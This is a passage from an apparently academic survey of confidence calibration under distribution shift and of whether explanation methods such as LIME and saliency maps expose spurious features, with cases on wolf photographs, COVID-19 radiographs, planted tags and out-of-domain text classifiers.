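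Unlabelled data from the new site are enough only if the engineer knows what kind of shift has occurred. For label shift, Popordanoska and colleagues showed in *LaSCal* (2024) how to estimate and reduce calibration error without new labels. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) corrects detectors of AI-generated images with a single number. An engineer can choose that number using a few new labels, or without any new labels under an assumption about the distribution of the logits.

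Under arbitrary shifts, every method needs labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that unlabelled inputs show how the features have changed but not how the labels now relate to them. Moreo proves that recalibrating a classifier, estimating how common each class is, and predicting the classifier's accuracy are equivalent problems, so a perfect solution to one would solve the others. An engineer who cannot tell how accurate a model is at a new hospital therefore cannot be sure that its scores are repaired.

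A small labelled sample can show that a confidence score is far too high but may not show whether to follow the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the model gave every prediction 90% confidence, 64% were right, and following the model was worthwhile only if its accuracy was above two thirds. If an engineer labelled 100 of the photographs and found 64 correct predictions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 73%. The interval is well below 90%, so the original score would clearly be too high, but it includes two thirds, so the engineer still could not tell whether users should follow the model.

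## Wolves in snow and COVID-19 radiographs: explanations that exposed a spurious feature

An engineer who cannot tell whether a model's confidence scores are accurate can still try to find out which features the model relies on. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Explanations have had their best-known successes in audits, where an investigator examines a model before other people rely on it.

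### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a perturbation method that works with any classifier. It explains a prediction about an image in four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with random patches hidden, and record the probability $f(z)$ that the classifier gives to the class for each copy $z$.
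3. Give each copy a weight $\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$, which shrinks as its distance $D$ from the original image $x$ grows.
4. Fit a simple linear model $g$ that predicts the probability from the list $z'$ of visible patches, by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

The linear model may use only a few patches, and its coefficients are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of hiding patches.

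For the earlier photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, no linear model fits all four of the classifier's probabilities (90% with both visible, 60% with only the bird, 70% with only the feeder and 10% with neither). With weights of 1 for the full picture, 0.5 for each copy with one part hidden and 0.1 for the copy with both hidden, the best fit gives the feeder 36 percentage points and the bird 26. With equal weights, it gives them 45 and 35, the same as the Shapley values. The feeder matters more either way, but the numbers depend on the weighting, a setting the user may never see.

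### Wolves, huskies and snow

To test whether people could spot a bad model, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, then saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right but mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations for the same photographs.

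| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work well in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but nearly half the students had already named snow from the predictions alone. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

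The experiment did not compare LIME with confidence scores, but if the classifier ignored the animal completely, a husky and a wolf on the same snow would get the same score, and no threshold could separate the wrong prediction from the correct one.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, question whether LIME's result for the husky photograph is sound. LIME hides a patch by filling it with the patch's average colour, so hidden snow still looks like snow. They tested this on a different classifier, which labelled the photograph "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. Hiding every patch except the most important one this way lowered the probability only to 77%, whereas using black instead lowered it to 9%.

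This flaw would make LIME understate the importance of snow rather than exaggerate it, and the results on the 60 photographs confirm that the planted classifier used the background. The flaw is more serious for an auditor who doesn't already know about the snow, because they might miss it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a flaw they had not planted. A text classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of training examples, almost always in the atheism class. The researchers removed many such features by hand and trained a second version.

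| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on websites about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, were good at picking the better classifier from explanations of a few posts. Confidence scores recalibrated on the held-out posts would have been higher for the worse classifier, averaging about 94% for the original and 89% for the cleaned version. The explanations let people use their knowledge that a header word has nothing to do with religion.

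### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, then predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such models to find out what they had learned.

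Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative radiographs from a US hospital with 408 positive ones, mostly from scientific publications. In the second, the positive and negative radiographs both came from the Valencia region of Spain, but from separate collections. The researchers tested each model on new radiographs from its own dataset and on radiographs from the other. The AUC in the table is the AUROC for separating positive from negative radiographs, not correct from incorrect predictions.

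| Training data | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

At the outside hospitals, the models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over chance. Simpler models did no better. The drop also remained when the researchers counted Spanish radiographs as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the sources defined a positive case probably don't explain it.

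To find out what the models used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect the output. They used a gradient method called expected gradients:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a randomly chosen COVID-negative training image and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method averages the gradient over blends of the two images, including some the model is less certain about, so it can detect features that an ordinary gradient misses when the prediction is confident.

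The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, image edges, the shoulders and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. These features differed between the sources because hospitals label images and position patients differently.

The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative radiographs into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the appearance of the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also often added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. Because the generative networks learned from the datasets rather than from the classifiers, their changes show which features could have served as shortcuts, but not how much the classifiers relied on each one.

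To check particular features, DeGrave and colleagues edited radiographs by hand. The table converts the outputs for their example images into probabilities of COVID-19.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive radiograph given a marker from a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative radiograph given a marker from a positive one | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative radiograph with the shoulders moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

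For each edit, the researchers made the same kind of change with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of those had a larger effect than the edit. This is much better evidence than a heat map alone because it shows that changing the suspected feature changes the output. However, no edit moved the probability across 50%, so the markers and shoulders were not the only features supporting these predictions.

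### What a confidence score would have told the investigators

On the original data, the scores separated the classes almost perfectly and gave no sign of a problem. The positive radiograph still scored 98.8% without its original marker, so a user could not have known from the score that the marker had mattered.

With labelled radiographs from the other dataset, an engineer could have detected the failure from the scores, because the AUC is calculated from them. Temperature scaling would have left the AUC at 0.76, because it does not change the order of two-class scores. But the engineer could not have identified the cause from the scores, and would need to know it to collect better data.

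DeGrave and colleagues did not report how well calibrated their models were. Zhang, Lam and colleagues measured confidence in a similar case in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026). They trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, then tested them on radiographs from another hospital system. Average confidence in wrong predictions was 70% to 83%, depending on the network and condition. Temperature scaling raised this to 74% to 86%, because the networks had been underconfident on the 202 familiar radiographs used to fit the scaling.

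Testing on outside data could therefore have revealed the failure without any explanation, but a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at outside hospitals too. Differences in patient positioning also carried over between their two datasets. Some of the AUC of 0.76 may have come from such shortcuts, and good calibration at both sites would not rule this out. Explanations have a clearer advantage here because an investigator can object to a feature before finding a hospital where it fails.

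However, the investigators already had strong reason to suspect a spurious feature. They knew that the positive and negative radiographs came from different sources, and they had the medical knowledge to recognise an irrelevant marker. The case does not show that someone without this knowledge would have found the problem. Researchers examine that question in controlled tests with an unknown feature.

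### Radiographs without lungs

An auditor can also hide the part of an image that should matter and see whether the model still works. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks to detect five conditions from full images, images without the lungs, and images with only the lungs. In some versions they blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs, so that the networks could not use the lungs' outline.

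Networks trained and tested with the rectangle blacked out still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, cropped along their edges.

Some of what remained in the images could have been medically relevant, since fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the masked area. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to examine a sample of the masked images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of the conditions in images without lungs, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were probably using features that a doctor would not use for diagnosis.

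Heat maps identified only some of these features. They showed that a network used pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart, a shortcut that a doctor can easily recognise. In images without the relevant region, the maps highlighted areas near the edges for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues add that explanations of single images may miss a pattern spread over the whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner.

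*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts instead of heat maps. It found that image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 radiographs, but found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

A heat map can also highlight the right region when the network is using an irrelevant feature of it. In a second test, Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye. Doctors look at the proportions of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but its size alone does not indicate glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc only in the glaucoma images, a network trained on discs alone perfectly separated images with and without glaucoma. The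 network may have been using the size of the visible area, but a heat map centred on the disc would have looked reassuring.

### Models trained without labels

If a foundation model learns a shortcut, the shortcut can spread to the many classifiers built on that model. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in models trained without class labels. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

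A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged equally over the two classes. On radiographs from the more varied of its two sources, this accuracy fell to 75.2%, and the classifier misclassified 10 of 25 negative radiographs as positive.

The researchers explained why PubMedCLIP represented two images as similar by scoring pairs of regions, one from each image. In the example pairs of COVID-19 radiographs, the similarity came from written annotations in the images. The researchers could use this method without knowing the source of each image or having access to the COVID-19 classifier. Comparing the classifier's accuracy across sources would have exposed the false alarms more simply, but only if someone had recorded the sources.

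Kauffmann and colleagues also used explanations to design tests and repairs. They found that CLIP, a general image model, relied on a logo when matching pictures of garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every picture reduced its accuracy in classifying trucks from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal features that responded most to text restored accuracy to 85.0%.

In another test, explanations showed that a detector of manufacturing defects relied on fine detail unrelated to the defects. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photographs, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input largely removed this sensitivity to the shrinking method. In both cases, the researchers used the explanation to predict how the model would fail, and the experiment confirmed the prediction. They did not compare the explanations with confidence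 scores.

### Auditing a model and judging a prediction

A heat map centred on a radiograph's side marker gives an auditor a reason to distrust the model, even if the prediction for that patient is right. But a doctor with one patient needs to know whether this particular prediction is wrong, and the map helps with that only if it tends to look different for right and wrong predictions.

Zhang and colleagues examined heat maps for one network's most confident diagnoses of a collapsed lung at the new hospital system. The map centred on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 correct diagnoses and in all eight false alarms. A doctor who rejected every diagnosis with this pattern would have avoided all the false alarms but kept only three of the correct diagnoses.

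The same maps could still be useful in an audit, because they suggest the network had learned where collapsed lungs usually appeared in its training data. A second network, whose maps were more varied, had a lower AUC for this condition on familiar radiographs (0.914 against 0.935) but a higher AUC on new radiographs (0.836 against 0.810). The evidence is tentative, because there were few maps and the margins of error for the AUCs overlapped.

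*Finding and removing Clever Hans* analyses attribution maps statistically across large datasets to find classes affected by spurious features, so auditors do not have to inspect every map by eye.

Once an audit has identified a spurious feature, an engineer may be able to adjust the confidence score to account for it. Kina and Petersen (2026) did this in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* for chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. If both groups are equally large, the odds of a collapsed lung, based on the drain alone, are 3 to 1 for patients with a drain and 1 to 3 for patients without one. If the association disappears, a model that learned these odds will overestimate the probability of a collapsed lung in patients with drains and underestimate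 it in patients without them.

Kina and Petersen recalibrated the scores separately for radiographs with and without drains, as if a collapsed lung were equally common in both groups. On cases that broke the usual pattern, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. On cases that followed it, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped. A hospital using this method would need to know whether each new radiograph showed a drain, but its doctors would not need a heat map to correct for the drain.

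## Planted tags and blurred backgrounds: looking for a spurious feature nobody has named

DeGrave and colleagues knew that their COVID-19 radiographs came from different sources before they looked at a heat map, and Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the snowy wolf photographs themselves. An engineer who receives a finished model may not know which spurious feature to suspect. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on a spurious feature and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone in that position.

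### Planting a feature

They used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In the training images of one class, they planted a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every image from the pre-puberty group.

A model does not always learn a planted feature. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) found clear reliance on the planted background sound for four pairs of sounds, such as birds with wind, but not for dogs with clocks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore checked each model with a spurious score. If $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $A(x)$ is the image with the feature added, and $c$ is the class that had the feature in training, the score is

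$$P\big(f(A(x)) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big).$$

For example, if adding the tag to 100 X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for a planted feature, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

An engineer who already suspects the tag can calculate this score without an explanation or any labels. Explanations would be most useful for features that nobody has thought to test.

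### Known features, unknown features and false alarms

The researchers compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They asked three questions:

- **Can the map reveal a known feature?** This measure compares a flawed model's map of an image containing the feature with an ideal map that marks only the feature. A high score is good.
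- **Can it warn of an unknown feature?** This compares the maps of a flawed and a sound model for an image without the feature. A high score is bad, because the flawed model looks normal.
- **Does it raise false alarms?** This compares the two models' maps for an image with the feature. A high score is bad, because the sound model looks flawed. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal map.

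The table gives scores for four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. The last column is for the blurred background, and the others are for the tag.

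| Images | Method | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm | Sound model against ideal map | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | First three | 0.65–0.67 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.46–0.56 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Knees | First three | 0.47–0.51 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
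| Dogs | First three | 0.71–0.79 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.29–0.31 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The maps usually marked a known tag but were poor at marking blur, which has no distinct outline. They also marked the tag for sound models, which ignored it. On dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of sound models matched the ideal map better (0.76) than those of flawed models (0.71), so an auditor could learn almost nothing from a highlighted tag about whether the model relied on it. The two kinds of model were easiest to tell apart with integrated gradients on hand X-rays, where the maps of flawed models scored 0.67 and those of sound models 0.46.

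The scores for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. For three of the methods they were between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps of flawed and sound models differed considerably even on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. The difference could be a useful warning, but an auditor normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison. Two sound models might also produce different maps, which the measure does not account for.

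Other kinds of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. Concept scores revealed reliance on the tag or stripes, but not on blur, when the researchers tested those concepts by name. Scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal a problem. An automatic method that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

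Rankings of influential training images could expose the tag if the auditor chose a test image that had one. However, a common quality check measures the share of top-ranked training images that come from the same class as the test image. That share was higher when the model was flawed, so an auditor who relied on it could become more confident in the worse model.

### Why heat maps mark features that a model ignores

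This is partly because integrated gradients, like the expected gradients that DeGrave and colleagues used, multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a reference image. If the reference image is black, a white pixel in a tag has a difference of 1 and a dark grey pixel in the background might have a difference of 0.2. If both pixels have the same average gradient, the white one gets five times the attribution.

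Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how much such visual properties matter. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three sets of photographs. In the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. When the watermark no longer predicted the animal, the AUROC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which shows that they had learned to use it.

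The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area typically received about twice the importance of an average pixel, even for networks that had never seen it in training. The watermark's presence in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. When the researchers compared the first two groups of networks, whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained only 2% to 3%.

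Reversing the colour scale, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, led two of the methods to give the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. The pictures still showed the same thing and the networks classified them about equally well, so these methods were responding largely to the numbers that encoded the image.

A model can also have a good reason to use a feature that carries no information about the label. Suppose a watermark adds the same brightness $w$ to an animal and to the background beside it. If the animal's own brightness is $s$ and the background is otherwise black, the two readings are $s + w$ and $w$. The model can recover $s$ by subtracting the second reading from the first. A faithful map would mark the second reading, but an engineer who stopped the model from using it would make the model worse. Clark and colleagues think visual prominence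 explains their results better than this kind of subtraction does, because networks trained with an uninformative watermark did not give it more importance than networks trained without one.

The experiments used one type of network with the methods' default settings, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The result does not overturn the wolf and COVID-19 findings, which the classifier's predictions or edited images supported. But it means a highlighted watermark or tag is weak evidence without such a check.

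Even a perfectly faithful map would not show which features are spurious. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that an explanation shows a model's reliance on a side marker in the same way as its reliance on cloudiness in the lungs.

### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features, but not the other. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

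| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, flawed model | Informed, sound model | Informed, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that no uninformed group clearly rejected the flawed model. Among informed participants, only those who saw concept scores gave it a median rating below 3, the middle of the scale.

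The same ratings can also be read more favourably. Without explanations, uninformed participants gave both models a median of 4. With SmoothGrad or concept scores, they gave the sound model 4 and the flawed one 3, and their ratings of the flawed model differed significantly from those of the group without explanations. These explanations apparently made people more doubtful about the flawed model in particular. Participants who saw influential training images gave both models a median of 3, so those images did not have this benefit.

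The importance of this difference depends on how the ratings are used. If a company used only models rated 4 or higher, the median SmoothGrad participant would have approved the sound model and rejected the flawed one. If it rejected only models rated 2 or lower, the heat maps would not have changed its decisions. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude, and could shift by a whole point if only a few people changed their ratings.

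The comparison group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment does not show whether heat maps would have helped people who already had confidence scores.

### Earlier tests with a background anyone could see

Participants had been more critical in an earlier study of a more obvious flaw. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The network could then tell skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal. Fifteen attribution methods produced maps highly similar to a reference map of the background, with scores of 0.78 to 0.98.

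The researchers also asked 54 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. With plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most participants said that the flawed model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model. When models had other faults, such as wrong training labels, participants relied mainly on the predictions rather than the maps. They could tell when a predicted breed was wrong, which might not be possible in an unfamiliar task.

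Another test shows why a normal-looking map can be misleading. The researchers used a network trained on clothing and networks trained on other data to produce maps for the same pictures of clothing, then compared the maps. The table gives the results for two methods. The rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Other network's training data | Gradient: similarity | Gradient: rank correlation | Guided backpropagation: similarity | Guided backpropagation: rank correlation |
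|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | −0.002 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

A network trained on digits has no class for a shirt, but its gradient map of a shirt looked much like the map from a network trained on clothing. Both maps probably traced the shirt's outline. But their pixel rankings were almost unrelated, so the maps differed in ways a person would be unlikely to notice.

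### A computer that reads the explanations

Could software use such differences to detect a flawed model? Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human auditor with a classifier. For each planted feature, they did the following:

1. They trained 100 image models that relied on the feature and 100 that did not.
2. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind, and trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it.
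3. They tested the classifier on new images and the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of model, the lowest possible average loss, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(E_{\text{flawed}}, E_{\text{sound}}),$$

where $E_{\text{flawed}}$ and $E_{\text{sound}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough to reach this minimum, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

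They also tested the 2022 similarity measures on invented heat maps. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known feature, close to the perfect score of 1. On the measure for unknown features, ideal maps scored 0.991 and noise maps scored 0.996. By contrast, the classifier was right 82% of the time with the ideal maps and 51% with noise. The similarity scores are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, and scores for different types of explanation can't be compared.

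The next table shows the classifier's accuracy when it used real explanations of models that recognised simple flat or three-dimensional shapes. The last column covers only images without the planted feature, from classes that had never had it.

| Shapes | Planted feature | Heat maps | Influential examples | Extracted concepts | Heat maps, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
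| Flat | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| Flat | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| Three-dimensional | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Three-dimensional | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% | 99.7% |
| Three-dimensional | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% | 98.4% |

All three types of explanation contained information about the flaw. With three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could identify a flawed model almost perfectly from heat maps of unrelated images, even though Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those maps that a person could use. Learning the spurious feature had apparently changed how the model processed other images too.

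This is a good reply to the claim that explanations contain no warning of an unknown feature, but it does not give an auditor a way to find one. The classifier had learned from 140 models whose flaws were known, and the test used the same planted feature. An engineer who could build that training set would already know which feature to test. A practical detector would have to detect features absent from its training set, such as stripes after training on planted squares.

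### Searching for spurious features automatically

Some methods search for suspicious features directly. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy, 2019) makes a heat map for every image and sorts similar maps into clusters for a person to inspect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested whether these clusters could identify which images contained a spurious feature. They got usable results for only five of nine versions of their datasets. The method worked best when the feature was background brightness. It failed when a hair-colour classifier relied on gender, which has no single place in a picture. Accuracy was as low as 20% for images that broke the usual pattern, which were rare in training, with only eight examples of some combinations.

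Delzer and Bender also tested a method that makes the auditor's question easier. It alters an image slightly to reverse the model's prediction, then asks a "teacher" whether the image still belongs to its original class. If a smile detector changes its prediction because a watermark has become bolder, a person can see that the expression is the same, even if they never suspected the watermark. The method then adds such images to the training data with their original labels.

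On synthetic images of squares, this raised average accuracy, with each group weighted equally, from 51.1% to 94.5%. In one version of the hair-colour task, it rose from 76.2% to 87.2%, but in one test on tissue slides it stayed at 75.4%. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, so the results do not show how well a person would do as the teacher.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole search for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short computer rules, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The system keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier favours that label even when the label is wrong, and has a language model edit out the pattern while preserving the meaning. If the edits significantly lower the probability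 of the associated label, the system flags the pattern as one the classifier relied on.

On MultiNLI, a task of comparing two sentences, the system confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for the classifier BERT and six for the classifier RoBERTa. Both classifiers learned from the same data, so correlations in the data alone would not have revealed this difference. The system confirmed no patterns in a sentiment task, which suggests that it does not report them every time. However, its main findings on MultiNLI were already well known, and the language model's training data may have included them.

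Automatic searches of image models have a similar limitation. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features a model relies on that rarely appear with the class in less biased data. It found bird feeders for hummingbirds and graffiti for freight cars, matching earlier findings. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a model's output probabilities, and identified water and branches as the suspicious features in Waterbirds. *ConceptScope* (2025) recovered planted features better than three earlier methods, but it searches the training images rather than the classifier, so it cannot show that a particular model uses what it finds.

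ConceptScope uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal features into many concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially suited to discovering concepts nobody specified in advance. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cautions that they often fail on out-of-distribution data and that finding spurious correlations remains difficult.

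These methods reduce the need for an engineer to guess the feature first, but they do not show that an uninformed person can find it by looking at heat maps. Most tests count a method as successful when it recovers a feature researchers already knew about, so they provide little evidence about unexpected ones. Once a method identifies a candidate feature, an engineer can test it by editing some inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did with radiographs. Comparing confidence scores before and after the edit could expose the problem, although a single score would not.

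## Text classifiers in new domains: whether attributions stay faithful

An explanation can make up for an unreliable confidence score only if it stays faithful on the data that made the score unreliable. Researchers have studied this mostly with text classifiers. They can shift the data by applying a classifier trained in one domain, such as film reviews, to another, such as restaurant reviews, and test an explanation by deleting words.

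### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*ERASER* (2019), a set of tests for explanations of text classifiers, uses two measures of faithfulness. Sufficiency is how much of the model's confidence in its prediction remains when the input contains only the words that the explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is how much of that confidence is lost when those words are removed from the full text. Both measures depend on the model as well as the explanation, so *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) adjusted them for the model's output on an empty text.

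Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, $p(R)$ for the highlighted words alone, $p(x \setminus R)$ for the text without them, and $p(\emptyset)$ for an empty text. If removing words never raises the probability, the adjusted measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{p(R) - p(\emptyset)}{p(x) - p(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus R)}{p(x) - p(\emptyset)}.$$

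Suppose a classifier gives the review "Delicious and at a good price" a 95% probability of being positive, and an explanation highlights "delicious". The classifier gives 85% for that word alone, 75% for the review without it and 55% for an empty text. The full review therefore raises the probability 40 points above the empty text. "Delicious" alone raises it 30 points, so sufficiency is 30/40, or 0.75. Removing the word from the review lowers the probability 20 points, so comprehensiveness is 20/40, or 0.5.

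### Higher scores in new domains

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, used these measures on six collections of reviews. Three had positive and negative labels: sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and business reviews (Yelp). The other three were Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, which also had a neutral label. The researchers trained the language model BERT on each collection and tested it on the other two in the same group, which gave 12 pairings. They compared five attribution methods with a random ranking of the words, and averaged the scores for highlights covering 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

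They expected explanations to become less faithful in new domains, as the classifiers' predictions became less accurate. The table averages their results over the six familiar test sets and the 12 pairings.

| Ranking of words | Sufficiency, familiar | Sufficiency, new | Comprehensiveness, familiar | Comprehensiveness, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Attention (the model's internal weights on words) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
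| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| DeepLift (change in activity from a blank input) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Input multiplied by gradient | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

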